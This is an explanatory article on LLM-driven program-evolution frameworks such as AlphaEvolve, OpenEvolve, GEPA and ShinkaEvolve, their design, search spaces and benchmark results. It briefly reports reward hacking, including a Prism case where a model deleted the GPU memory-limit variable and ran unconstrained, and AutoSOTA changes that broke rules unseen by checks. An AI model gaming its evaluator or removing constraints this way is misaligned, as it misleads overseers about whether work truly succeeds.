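# AI systems that evolve algorithms and optimise real-world systems: scope, evaluation and safety

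## What these systems are and how they work

An evolution framework is software that improves a program by repeated trial. A large language model, an AI system that writes text and code, rewrites the program, and an automatic test runs the new version and scores it. The framework keeps versions that score well and passes some of them back to the model for the next rewrite. A run may take dozens to thousands of rounds. Engineers and mathematicians have used these frameworks on schedulers (the rules that decide which machine runs which job), databases, chip circuits and open mathematical problems. Some of the results are in daily use. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), which announced the best-known framework, describes a scheduling rule that had already run in Google's data centres for over a year.

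A candidate is any program the model proposes during the search. The evaluator is the code that runs a candidate, checks that it is valid and scores it. The evolved program is the candidate the search finally selects, and the baseline is the program it has to beat, usually one that people wrote. A workload is the set of tasks or requests on which a program runs.

Much of the remaining terminology comes from biology. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which describes AlphaEvolve's use on mathematical problems, the model "mutates" promising programs and the evaluator is the "fitness function". Unlike mutation in nature, which is blind, the model's changes can be directed, because the prompt contains the program, its score and often the error message from a failed run.

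### Neighbouring methods

In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) at UC Berkeley call the approach AI-Driven Research for Systems (ADRS), after their own field, the study of computer systems such as networks and databases. They divide research on system performance into five stages: formulating the problem, building a way to test answers, devising a solution, evaluating it and writing the paper. ADRS automates only devising and evaluating the solution. The 31 PhD students they surveyed at one US university reported spending 21.5% of their time on algorithm design and 20.1% on evaluation. The sample is small, but it gives a rough idea of how much research time these two stages take.

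Tuning is narrower than evolving an algorithm. It searches for good values for settings that a programmer has already exposed, such as cache size, and leaves the program's logic unchanged. Some earlier uses of machine learning in systems replaced a component, such as a network congestion controller, with a trained model whose behaviour is encoded in numerical weights that nobody can read. An evolution framework instead produces ordinary source code, which an engineer can inspect, debug and edit.

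Coding assistants such as Cursor or Claude Code are harder to separate from these systems. In ordinary use, a programmer asks an assistant for a change, reviews the result and asks again, so the programmer does the selecting. An evolution framework instead selects programs from a whole population by their scores. But an assistant can also edit, test and retry without supervision, so the difference is probably one of degree. In October 2025 the Berkeley group listed assistants as a separate category. Two months later, the group's *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted them as instances of ADRS.

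Systems that write whole papers also choose the question, survey the literature and report the findings. Cheng and colleagues deliberately left out these tasks. They saw less risk of hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce confident falsehoods, in the search itself, which can rely on measured running times.

### One round of the loop

A small geometry problem illustrates the mechanics well because its test is simple. The task is to place 26 non-overlapping circles inside a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve reached a sum of 2.635. *OpenEvolve* (2025), the launch article for an open-source framework of the same name, describes an attempt to repeat the result.

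The user first supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator. The starting program can be crude. In the OpenEvolve run, it placed one circle in the middle and two rings of circles around it, and the radii summed to about 1.87. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) defines the evaluator as a function $h$ that maps a solution to one or more numbers, which the search tries to maximise. For the circles, $h$ has to run the candidate program, check that no circles overlap or cross the boundary, and add up the radii.

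ADRS has five components, and each round passes through them in order. The *prompt generator* assembles the text sent to the language model: the problem statement, the current program, some earlier programs with their scores, and any background the user adds. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the task is to improve an image classifier. The prompt contains an earlier program with an accuracy of 0.796, the current one with 0.862, and a request for a new idea. According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, the default prompt includes only the block of code that the model may change, which saves space. An option adds the fixed code around it, which helps when a change depends on the program's wider structure.

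The *solution generator* sends this prompt to one or more models. AlphaEvolve in 2025 used two, a fast one (Gemini 2.0 Flash) for most proposals and a slower, stronger one (Gemini 2.0 Pro) for occasional better ones. The reply is usually an edit, which quotes an exact stretch of existing code and then gives its replacement. In the classifier example, the model's edits make the network deeper and replace the training rule. The framework applies the edits to the parent program to produce a new candidate. For short programs, or when a small edit is not enough, the model can rewrite the code in full.

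Next the *evaluator* runs the candidate. This takes little computing for a circle packing, but AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing on a single candidate when the problem needs it. To avoid wasting that time on poor programs, many users set up a cascade, in which a candidate has to do well on small, easy tests before it reaches the more demanding ones. For computer systems the evaluator is usually a simulator, a simplified software model of the real system. According to Cheng and colleagues, this is because the code of a real system is often too large for a language model's prompt, and a simulator can run orders of magnitude faster. The evaluator can return text as well as numbers. OpenEvolve copies error messages and compiler warnings into the next prompt, so even a crash yields some information. A flaw in the evaluator can let the search find programs that score highly without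 doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

*Storage* then records the candidate with its score, its output and any feedback. The *solution selector* picks stored programs for the next prompt, including a parent for the model to change and usually a few others as inspiration. The loop stops when a candidate is good enough, the budget runs out or somebody ends it.

In the OpenEvolve run, the tenth generation had a hexagonal arrangement scoring about 2.18, and the hundredth had a staggered grid scoring about 2.32. The final program used a standard numerical optimiser to set the circles' positions and radii, rather than placing the circles by formula as earlier programs had, and reached 2.634. Frameworks often succeed on mathematical problems this way, by evolving a program that searches for the answer rather than evolving the answer itself.

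### The outer loop

The last large improvement, though, came with help from the developer. When progress stalled, he started a second phase with a new system prompt that suggested optimisation techniques to the model. He also raised the number of separate populations from four to five and loosened the preference for top scorers. The winning program then used an optimisation technique. The model still had to write the program and make it work, but the developer's hint deserves part of the credit for the discovery.

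A person can steer the search by watching the candidates and adding guidance to later prompts, an optional process that Cheng and colleagues call the outer loop. AlphaEvolve as first described had no built-in way to do this, but its users steer it by stopping a run, changing the set-up and starting again. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who work with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months on this process, learning from early results which constraints they had failed to state and which scoring rules led towards valid solutions.

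### Why the search keeps variety

The simplest selector would always return the best program so far. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, explain that this tends to fail because the search settles on a local optimum, a program that no modest change improves although a quite different one would beat it. In one of the Berkeley runs, which aimed to evolve an algorithm for spreading the parts of an AI model over several processors, a zigzag placement pattern brought no gain when it first appeared and sometimes made the balance worse. It helped only after later candidates applied it at several stages of the algorithm, and a selector that kept only the best program would probably have lost it.

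So every framework divides its effort between exploitation, which means refining what already scores well, and exploration, which means working on programs that currently look worse. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, offer a formula that works as a dial between the two. Rank the $n$ stored programs from best ($r = 1$) to worst, and choose program $i$ as parent with probability

$$p_i = \frac{r_i^{-\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j^{-\alpha}}.$$

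With $\alpha = 0$, every program is equally likely to be drawn. As $\alpha$ grows, the best program is drawn nearly every time. With three programs and $\alpha = 1$, the chances from best to worst are 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11.

The alternative formula also accounts for how often the search has already used a program. Each program gets the weight $w_i = s_i h_i$. The factor $s_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the program's score, passing one half at the median, and $h_i = 1/(1 + N_i)$, where $N_i$ is the number of children the program already has. A program with the median score and no children therefore has weight 0.5. A top-scoring program with four children has at most 0.2, so the search selects it less often.

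The framework preserves variety by dividing programs into several groups, called islands, that evolve separately and occasionally exchange a few programs. A kind of program that takes over one island need not take over the rest. OpenEvolve arranges its islands in a ring for migration. The Berkeley group ran it with five islands and moved the top 10% of programs every five generations. ShinkaEvolve never migrates an island's best program, so that the islands do not all converge on the same program.

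MAP-Elites is an archive that keeps the best program of each kind. The user chooses a few traits, and the framework divides each into bands to form a grid. OpenEvolve's built-in traits are the length of the code and its structural difference from other programs. With ten bands each, the grid has 100 cells. A new candidate competes only with the program already in its cell. A short packing program that scores 2.18 can therefore stay in the archive alongside a long one that scores 2.32, which keeps its simpler idea available for later prompts. Novikov and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve's database only as inspired by a combination of MAP-Elites and islands. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a project on encryption code for Google's own chips, adds that only correct, high-ranking programs go back into the database.

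Pareto selection starts from the observation that an average hides a lot. In general, a program is on the Pareto frontier if no other program is at least as good on every measure and better on one. GEPA, whose name is short for Genetic-Pareto, applies a stricter version to individual test cases. It finds the top scorer on each case, drops any program that another one dominates, and draws a parent from the remainder with probability proportional to the number of cases on which it comes top. Suppose four programs have these scores on four workloads:

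| Program | Workload 1 | Workload 2 | Workload 3 | Workload 4 | Average | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 52.5 | 1/4 |
| Q | 70 | 70 | 70 | 60 | 67.5 | 1/2 |
| R | 60 | 60 | 60 | 80 | 65 | 1/4 |
| S | 65 | 65 | 65 | 55 | 62.5 | 0 |

A greedy selector would always pick Q. GEPA picks Q half the time and also sometimes picks P, which has the worst average but contains something that works very well on workload 1. It never picks S, which does reasonably well on every workload but always worse than Q.

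### Three open-source frameworks compared

OpenEvolve follows AlphaEvolve's design closely. GEPA began as a tool for improving prompts, the written instructions inside an AI system, and the Berkeley group applied it to code. Its distinctive step is reflection, in which the model receives a record of the parent's run and the evaluator's comments, and must identify what caused the failures before proposing a change. Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's internal weights using only a numerical reward. GEPA did 6% better on average over six tasks and needed up to 35 times fewer trial runs. The result favours written feedback over a score alone, although the methods also differed in that GEPA changed prompts and reinforcement learning changed weights.

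ShinkaEvolve, from Sakana AI, is designed to waste fewer candidates. Before it tests a candidate, it converts the code into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares this with the embeddings of stored programs. If the similarity exceeds a threshold such as 0.95, a language model judges whether the candidate is different enough to be worth running. ShinkaEvolve also shifts work towards whichever language model has recently produced the largest improvements, and it periodically summarises what has worked and adds the advice to later prompts. On the circle-packing problem, it beat AlphaEvolve's result within 150 candidates.

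Cheng and colleagues ran all three frameworks on the same ten tasks. In their set-up the main differences were these:

| | OpenEvolve | GEPA | ShinkaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of parent | One per island, from the high-scoring archive, by exploration or at random | A draw from the programs that are best on some test case | A weighted draw from a Pareto archive, with bonuses for novelty and for having few children |
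| What the model receives | The parent, three top programs and two chosen for variety | The parent, with scores and records from a small batch of tests | The parent, six other programs and advice from earlier rounds |
| Invalid programs | No correctness check; the score decides | A candidate must first improve on its parent in the small batch | Only correct programs can take part in evolution |
| Cost of a round | One model call | About one model call and 6 to 11 evaluations | One model call and one embedding call, plus 12 model calls every ten rounds |

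ShinkaEvolve's strict rule saves effort, but a broken program can contain a good idea. When the Berkeley group added automatic repair to OpenEvolve, a candidate that had hit a 600-second time limit was turned into a program that finished in 2.6 seconds, the best result of its run. GEPA's small batch can lead it to reject good proposals when scores vary randomly. On a network simulation with randomised start times, GEPA rejected 89 to 97% of proposals, including some valid ones that had scored badly by chance.

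None of the three designs was clearly best. OpenEvolve, the most successful framework, came first in nine of 20 comparisons across ten tasks, each run with two language models. Each framework had 100 rounds, which equalised the number of candidates but not the number of model calls. By the figures in the table, ShinkaEvolve makes about 220 calls in 100 rounds and OpenEvolve makes 100. Costs are low either way, at no more than $30 a run for any task. OpenEvolve's documentation gives a cost of between one cent and 60 cents a round, depending on the model. These figures exclude the researchers' time, which Cheng and colleagues put at a few hours to a few days per problem.

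### Origins

Programmers have used genetic programming to evolve code for decades. Cheng and colleagues trace island populations to work by Tanese in 1989 and MAP-Elites to Mouret and Clune in 2015. Those methods lacked a good source of changes, since most random edits to a program break it.

In 2023 Google DeepMind presented FunSearch, which used a language model to evolve a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines to find new mathematical objects. It needed millions of samples from small models, and larger models brought no benefit. AlphaEvolve followed on 14 May 2025. It evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language, can optimise several metrics at once, needs only thousands of samples and performs better as the underlying model improves. Its best-known early result was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer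 than Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm requires.

Google did not release AlphaEvolve's code, and the developer Asankhaya Sharma published OpenEvolve six days later. GEPA and ShinkaEvolve appeared later that year, and the Berkeley group's first ADRS paper is dated 13 October 2025. Google opened AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers in December (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) and to all of them on 9 July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026). The commercial service divides the work much as the research version did. Google provides the models, the program database and the prompt sampler, and the customer has to build the evaluator, according to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*.

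### Three views of the method

Cheng and colleagues argue that performance research suits the loop unusually well, because speed and cost are easy to measure reliably, and that researchers should hand over much of algorithm design. More sceptical observers give most of the credit to the people who choose the problem, the search space and the evaluator, and little to the particular search method. Other critics worry that an evolved program can beat the baseline on every workload in the evaluator and still do worse on valid workloads that nobody thought to include.

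## What they can change: the kinds of search space

A search space is the set of all results a search could reach, given what it is allowed to change. The user sets it, mostly by deciding which text the language model may edit. Scepticism about the method rests largely on the fact that the search cannot find a program outside the space the user has set, however long it runs.

### From one number to a whole repository

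The narrowest search spaces contain only numerical settings. *AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes the code behind published AI papers and tries to beat their results. One paper's method forecasts financial data by simulating many random price paths. Among other changes, the system varied the number of paths and settled on 300, because larger numbers gave worse results. This step is ordinary tuning that older software could have done.

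A wider search space lets the system change one function inside a fixed program. In a Berkeley task called Cloudcast, the program plans how to send copies of a dataset between clouds at the lowest cost. The model is supposed to rewrite only the function that picks the route and leave the rest of the program unchanged, including the simulator that calculates the cost.

When several parts of a program are worth changing, the user can put markers around them. Another Berkeley task, Prism, assigns AI models to GPUs, the processors that run most of them. The limit on each GPU's memory can be placed outside the marked block, where the model editing the program cannot change it. When Cheng and colleagues allowed rewrites of the full file, the model deleted the variable that held the limit. The new program then caught the resulting error and kept running without a limit. Markers do not always restrict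 the model. In DeepEvolve, the system behind *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), the model adds markers to label its changes and can put new ones around any other code it edits.

AlphaEvolve can evolve a whole file. The widest search space is a repository, which contains all the files that make up a piece of software. In *Where Autonomy Belongs*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran their framework EvoTrias on Google's OR-Tools, an optimisation toolkit of about 680,000 lines, without marking a region for it to edit.

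A model may be allowed to read much more than it can change. *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026) describes a system in which the model can read the entire code base, along with earlier programs, their scores and their logs. It may edit only designated files, and a check after each proposal enforces this restriction.

### Prompts, scaffolds and hardware

Search spaces also differ in the kind of text they contain. GEPA originally searched over the wording of prompts. Other systems can search over the agent scaffold, the code around a language model that controls which calls and tools it uses to do a task. *RHO* (2026) compares a search that may edit only an agent's standing instructions with one that may also rewrite the code of the agent's three tools. In both cases the agent controls a simulated robot and everything else is identical, so the comparison isolates the effect of the wider search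 space.

The Berkeley group also evolved a scaffold for a team of AI agents that write software together. Their summary lists a 7% improvement on the ProgramDev benchmark, but over three runs the best framework averaged 0.333, against 0.380 for the human design.

Low-level code for GPUs and similar chips is a good target because small changes in how data moves can matter a lot. The encryption code in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* is one example. AutoSOTA found similar kinds of gains in FR-Spec, which speeds up language models by guessing several words ahead and then checking the guesses. AutoSOTA moved one check from the ordinary processor to the GPU and removed repeated waits between the two, but the largest gain came from deleting a faulty line that had spoiled some of the guesses. Output rose from 675 to 765 tokens (short pieces of text) a second.

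A chip design also begins as text in a language that describes circuits, so a framework can rewrite it like any other program. *HORIZON*, the system in *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026), gives each design problem its own repository and saves every attempt with its test results.

### Searching for an answer, a builder or a searcher

In mathematics, the user must also decide what kind of thing to look for. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. They explain the choice with a puzzle in which the goal is to join pairs of 50 points with as many lines as possible, without creating a triangle or a closed loop of four lines.

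A system can search for the answer itself. For example, a computer can start with a random network, add or remove one line at a time, and keep the changes that raise the score. The score is the number of lines minus a penalty for forbidden triangles and loops. Each step takes almost no computation, but the search often gets stuck at a messy local optimum.

A system can instead search for a program that builds the answer, and score each program by the network it produces. Calling a language model takes vastly more compute than adding a line to a network, but the search may need thousands or millions of times fewer candidates. Many of the best mathematical objects, including the optimal network for this puzzle, have short descriptions in code. No simple program builds most of the messy ones, so a search among programs tends to avoid them.

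When scoring takes very little compute, brute force is still hard to beat. For most problems the four researchers therefore had AlphaEvolve search for programs that themselves search. Each program has a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to find the best network it can, and receives that network's score. One slow call to the language model thus starts a search that takes little compute and can examine millions of networks. Each program is also given the best network found so far and has to improve on it. As the run progresses, the highest-scoring programs may shift from ones that explore broadly to ones that make fine adjustments.

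This approach makes the result harder to understand, because the final network can come from a chain of specialised programs and reading them doesn't reveal why the network is good. The winning circle-packing program in the OpenEvolve run, which called a numerical optimiser, has the same drawback.

To find patterns that people could read, Georgiev and colleagues asked for a program that builds a good answer at every size, and scored each candidate on many sizes at once. One such problem uses a grid of $p \times p \times p$ points, where $p$ is a prime number and the coordinates wrap around, so that the number after $p-1$ is 0. A Kakeya set is a set of these points that contains a full line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most

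$$\tfrac{1}{4}p^3 + \tfrac{7}{8}p^2 - \tfrac{1}{8}$$

points for every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. For $p = 5$ this is 53 of the 125 points. The two leading terms match the best earlier result, so the improvement is only in the small remaining term. AlphaEvolve generalised better when it saw its own earlier solutions only for small sizes, perhaps because it then had to find the underlying idea.

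Most problems in computer systems also need a general program. A scheduler, for example, has to handle jobs that have not yet arrived. One Berkeley task is to reorder the rows and fields of a table so that a language model can reuse its work from one row to the next. A table with $n$ rows and $m$ fields has $n!\,(m!)^n$ possible orderings, or about $2 \times 10^{27}$ for ten rows and five fields. Every new table needs its own ordering, so finding one for a single table would be of little use.

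### Starting programs, libraries and hints

Two searches that are allowed to edit the same code can still explore very different programs, because each tends to stay near its starting point. The Berkeley group saw this in a scheduling problem, where the goal is to finish a job by its deadline as cheaply as possible. Cloud companies sell spare machines, called spot instances, at 60 to 90% below the normal price, but can take them back at any time.

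The best published policy, Uniform Progress, compares the job's progress with a steady schedule and switches between spot and normal machines accordingly. A simpler greedy policy uses spot machines until the deadline is at risk. Cheng and colleagues got better results when they started the search from the greedy policy than when they started it from Uniform Progress. They explain that a starting program close to the best known solution can limit the search to small adjustments to its existing logic.

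A starting program can also be too weak. In the table-reordering task, the search made no progress from a program that never moved the columns, but from the published algorithm it found a version three times as fast within 100 rounds. Starting the islands from programs with different structures worked best. One island then reached a combined score for reuse and speed of 0.7755, compared with at most 0.74 when every island started from the published algorithm. Cheng and colleagues recommend three to five varied starting programs.

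Access to libraries of ready-made code affects how deep the changes go. In the task of spreading the parts of an AI model over several GPUs, the Berkeley group found that replacing custom code with functions from the PyTorch library gave only trivial speedups. They suggest withholding such functions when the aim is a new algorithm. But their results on this task are mixed, since much of the final speed came from replacing slow loops with PyTorch operations. Withholding the library makes little sense for someone who only wants a faster program.

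Too much access to a program's internals can also waste effort. On Cloudcast, the model spent rounds adjusting irrelevant details of the simulator when the prompt included them. Giving it only the function to improve and a few helpers, such as one that supplies the network's prices, kept the search on the routing problem.

Hints narrow the search, which can help or hurt the result. In transaction scheduling, the program chooses an order for database operations so that fewer of them conflict. Hints about batching (handling operations in groups) pushed the search towards poor designs. Without those hints, OpenEvolve found a greedy policy that was 30% faster.

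On other tasks, a hint helped after the search had stalled. Progress on the GPU-balancing task stopped after 12 rounds with a general prompt. The researchers then suggested proportional allocation, and the search produced Hamilton's method, an old rule for sharing out seats in the US Congress. The rule gives each state the whole-number part of its share, then gives the leftover seats to the states with the largest fractions. In this task, the method allocated copies of busy parts of the model running on the GPUs. The hint raised the score by 28% and helped bring the total improvement to 60%. On Cloudcast, a hint about sharing routes between destinations raised the score by 48%, while a run that kept the general prompt made no further progress. Cheng and colleagues therefore advise starting without hints about the method and adding them once progress stops.

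A hint can be useful even if it contains no method. Georgiev and colleagues worked on Nikodym sets in a grid of $q^2$ points, where $q$ is the square of a prime. For every point of the grid, a Nikodym set must contain a line through that point, except perhaps the point itself. The aim is again a small set, so it should leave out as many points as possible. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve left out a number of points that grows at most like $q \log q$. The researchers then told it that a set leaving out about $q^{3/2}$ points exists, but gave no construction. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and eventually matched it up to smaller terms. The difference between the results with and without the hint grows without limit as $q$ increases.

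This experiment depended on knowing the right target in advance, and someone working on an open problem usually doesn't know it. More generally, though, the researchers report that AlphaEvolve always performed much better when its users were experts in the problem.

### Which problems suit the method

Cheng and colleagues look for three properties in a problem. One is isolation, meaning that the logic to improve is in a small, self-contained part of the system, as it is in schedulers, cache managers and load balancers. Consensus protocols, by which a group of computers agrees on one order of events even if some of them fail, lack this property because the parts that store data, send messages and detect failures depend closely on one another. A change to the messages one computer sends may require a change to how another processes them.

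The evaluation must also reliably establish which of two programs performs better and whether both still do the same job. Checking that they do the same job is easy for a load balancer, because any copy of the right service can answer a request. It is much harder for a database's query plan, the series of steps that produces the answer to a query. If the model can rewrite a plan freely, no general method can decide whether the old and new plans always give the same answer. Some changes are provably safe, such as changing the order in which the database combines tables, so a search limited to those changes avoids this problem.

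Finally, each evaluation has to be quick. If one took 12 hours, 300 rounds run one after another would last 150 days. The Berkeley group had little success with compressing the weights of an AI model, one of its tasks that was slow to evaluate. The evolved method compressed the model to about the same size as the best existing method did, but the compressed model was 14.2% worse on a standard measure of how well it predicts text.

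The group also expects less benefit on problems that existing solvers handle. An integer linear programming solver, for example, finds whole numbers that maximise or minimise a total under given constraints. Given enough time, it can also prove that no better solution exists, which an evolved rule of thumb cannot do.

In mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve does best when the score rises gradually as a candidate improves. In a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch, a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than a count of touching pairs, which gives no credit for near misses. The method is also better suited to finding examples than to proving limits. A circle packing whose radii sum to 2.635 proves that this total is possible, but not whether a better packing exists.

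### What has changed with whole repositories

The restriction to isolated changes has loosened the most. In 2025 the frameworks mostly asked a model for one reply per candidate, so the relevant code had to fit in the prompt. Newer systems use a coding agent, which can search files, run commands and fix its mistakes before it submits a candidate. Darwin, the system in *Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems* (2026), places such an agent inside an evolutionary loop and applies it to existing data systems. In a single step, the loop selects a candidate to change and an idea to test on it.

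An earlier example, SATLUTION (2025), evolved whole repositories of SAT solvers, programs that determine whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* reports that SATLUTION outperformed the human-designed winners of the field's competition.

Ai and colleagues measured how much the evolutionary loop adds to an agent. They gave EvoTrias the OR-Tools repository and asked it to improve the CP-SAT solver's local search, which refines an existing solution through small changes. The relevant code is spread over several functions and files, so the agent had to find it, decide what to edit and keep the pieces consistent.

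After 50 rounds, the patched solver scored 13.2% above the original on 300 problems from a solver competition, and 16.9% above it on a subset of 60. The same agent, refining its own patch for 50 rounds without EvoTrias, gained 4.6% and 2.2%. These problems also guided the search, so the gains could be smaller on other problems. Still, the result weakens the claim that the method needs a small, isolated piece of code. It also qualifies the advice about solvers, since a solver can itself be the program to evolve. It is weaker evidence about consensus protocols, where the difficulty comes from separate machines that interact and fail as well as from the amount of code.

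On small problems the extra freedom may bring little. In a comparison on circle packing and a signal-processing task, EvoTrias used as many tokens to produce 50 candidates as frameworks that make a single call used to produce 102 to 158. EvoTrias still had the highest average on both tasks, but its lead over the best of those frameworks was under 1%.

Li and colleagues ran AutoSOTA on the code of 125 AI papers and report improvements on 105, with an average of about five hours per paper. They class 64 of the improvements as changes to the algorithm, with an average gain of 8.82%, and the other 41 as parameter tuning, with an average gain of 5.67%. Access to a whole repository therefore often led only to better settings. To discourage this, the system requires a structural idea whenever the last three changes were all to parameters.

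Reliable evaluation remains a problem at this scale. Li and colleagues attribute the 20 failures to rule-breaking changes that the system's own checks missed. Some of the successes are also debatable. On a program that plans delivery routes, AutoSOTA cut the gap to the best possible route from 0.914% to 0.444%, which counts as a 51.4% improvement, but the new version takes about 103 seconds to run, compared with 3.7 seconds for the old one.

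The need for fast evaluation has changed less. Li and colleagues began with 2,347 papers that had usable code and tried 745 of them. They dropped those whose software would not install and those where one run of the experiment took more than four GPU-hours. That left the 125, so AutoSOTA's success rate applies only to research that is fairly quick to test.

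## The case for automating performance research

Cheng and colleagues at Berkeley expect language models to do unusually well on performance problems because systems research is one of the few fields with quick, reliable tests. Researchers can check whether a scheduler is faster mostly by running and timing it, whereas checking an essay can be as hard as writing one. Performance problems also make up a large part of the field. In the group's brief survey of five leading conferences on systems, networks and databases, over a third of the papers had a performance algorithm as their main contribution.

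### The argument

A researcher can measure performance by putting a new rule into the system, running it on representative workloads and comparing its speed or cost with the baseline's. Correctness is often easy to check as well, because a change that only makes a system faster should not change its output. A short script can confirm that a load balancer has placed every task, or that a router has forwarded every packet.

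Usually only a small amount of code has to change, such as the core logic of a scheduler, so people can read what the search produces. The group reports that it understood every evolved program in its case studies. Finally, systems researchers already use simulators to try out ideas, so a search needs few resources even if most of its candidates are useless. One task's simulator has 168 lines of code, and another's has about 200.

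The last two points are weaker than the first two. The evolved programs are readable but not quick to audit, averaging 262 lines with OpenEvolve, 406 with GEPA and 458 with ShinkaEvolve. On a network task, the longer programs that GPT-5 wrote for ShinkaEvolve contained memory errors that Gemini's shorter ones did not. Cheng and colleagues also concede that it is hard to build a simulator of a database or an operating system that is accurate and needs little compute.

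They also argue that a search using a language model may find techniques a specialist would overlook, because the model's training covers many more fields than any specialist knows. For example, in a task to repair faulty traffic counts from network routers, the best evolved program uses Kirchhoff's current law. The law states that as much electric current leaves a junction as enters it, and the same holds for data passing through a router. The program scored 95% on repairs, compared with 86% for the published method.

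One of the group's examples is less convincing. A search for better network congestion control, the rules for slowing down senders when a network is busy, started from a version of PowerTCP, a published method that already calculated a power signal from changes in delay. The group still credits the search with bringing the physical idea of power into congestion control. The search's most useful change was much simpler. It made new senders start at a tenth of full speed, which cut average queues by 49% with almost no loss of throughput in a test where ten senders start at nearly the same moment.

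### Ten tasks and three frameworks

The group's first study, in October 2025, was exploratory. Cheng and colleagues say that different students ran its 11 tasks in parallel over the summer, mostly with OpenEvolve and sometimes with very different settings. The December study was more systematic. It compared OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve on ten tasks, using GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro in turn to write the programs. Each combination was run three times for 100 rounds, making 180 runs in total. A run took roughly one to eight hours and cost at most $30.

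Each task therefore has six mean scores, one for each pairing of a framework with a model. The table compares the best of these scores with the human result. Higher scores are better unless marked.

| Task | Human result | Best mean | Framework and model | Means that beat the human result, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing network measurements | 0.822 | 0.954 | OpenEvolve, Gemini 3 | 6 |
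| Copying data between clouds, or Cloudcast (lower is better) | 626 | 690 | GEPA, GPT-5 | 0 |
| Expert load balancing | 0.127 | 0.134 | GEPA, GPT-5 | 1 |
| Placing AI models on GPUs, or Prism | 21.9 | 26.3 | ShinkaEvolve, GPT-5 | 6 |
| Reordering tables | 0.692 | 0.729 | OpenEvolve, Gemini 3 | 6 |
| Transaction scheduling | 2,725 | 4,239 | OpenEvolve, GPT-5 | 6 |
| Spot instances, one region (lower is better) | 101.7 | 95.7 | GEPA, Gemini 3 | 2 |
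| Spot instances, several regions (lower is better) | 92.3 | 79.5 | GEPA, GPT-5 | 6 |
| Multi-agent optimisation | 0.380 | 0.333 | OpenEvolve, GPT-5 | 0 |
| Network congestion control | 69.0 | 115.2 | OpenEvolve, Gemini 3 | 5 |

On eight of the ten tasks, at least one of the six means beat the human result. This count is generous because it uses only the best mean for each task. Of all 60 means, 38 beat the human result, four equalled it at the published precision and 18 fell short.

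On Cloudcast, the best mean cost was 10% higher than the human solution's. The search found the main idea, which is to send one copy to a cheap intermediate region and distribute it from there. That made the transfers 31% cheaper than sending a separate copy to each destination, but people had already refined the idea further.

On multi-agent optimisation, the best mean was 0.047 (12%) below the human score. With only three runs and a standard deviation of 0.15, that gap could easily be due to chance. The 7% improvement in the group's summary seems to refer to a different measurement, in which the share of successful programs rose from 40% to 47%.

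Some of the wins are equally uncertain. In load balancing, the only mean above the human result was 0.134, which is less than one standard deviation (0.01) ahead. *AdaEvolve* (2026), which tests a later framework on the group's tasks, describes the tasks' evaluators as noisy. The human results used for comparison also vary in strength. Nobody had published a policy for spot instances in several regions, so the "human" result there is the group's own extension of a single-region policy.

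Later runs have improved on these scores. When the ADRS Team put its December 2025 results on a public leaderboard, the human solution was still first on Cloudcast. By October 2026, *Organon* (2026) had reported that OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and two newer frameworks all beat the human solution, though only by about 1%, with costs of 618 to 620. OpenEvolve's best mean in the Berkeley study was 708, so most of its improvement probably came from stronger models or a different set-up rather than a new search method. All four frameworks also beat the human results on load balancing, table reordering and Prism. They reached the same score on Prism, which suggests that this task has little room for improvement.

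### Expert load balancing

The group's best-known result concerns mixture-of-experts models, which are language models that contain many sub-networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. Some experts are used much more than others. A program has to divide the experts among GPUs, copy the most heavily used ones and rearrange them all when demand changes. It should spread the load evenly and finish quickly.

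The starting program, published by the AI company DeepSeek, sorts the experts by load and assigns each in turn to the least busy GPU with room. Each placement changes the GPU loads that determine the next one, so the program places the experts one at a time in a slow Python loop and takes 693 milliseconds.

The evolved program replaces the loop with a zigzag. Number the sorted experts $i = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$, starting with the busiest, and let $P$ be the number of GPUs. Divide $i$ by $P$ to get a whole-number quotient $b$ and a remainder $r$. The expert then goes to GPU number

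$$g(i) = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } b \text{ is even} \\ P - 1 - r & \text{if } b \text{ is odd.} \end{cases}$$

The first $P$ experts go to the GPUs from left to right, the next $P$ from right to left, and so on. Suppose eight experts with loads 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 are placed on four GPUs, so $P = 4$. The first pass gives the GPUs, from left to right, loads of 8, 7, 6 and 5. The second pass runs backwards and adds 1, 2, 3 and 4 to them, which brings every GPU to 9. If both passes ran from left to right, the totals would be 12, 10, 8 and 6.

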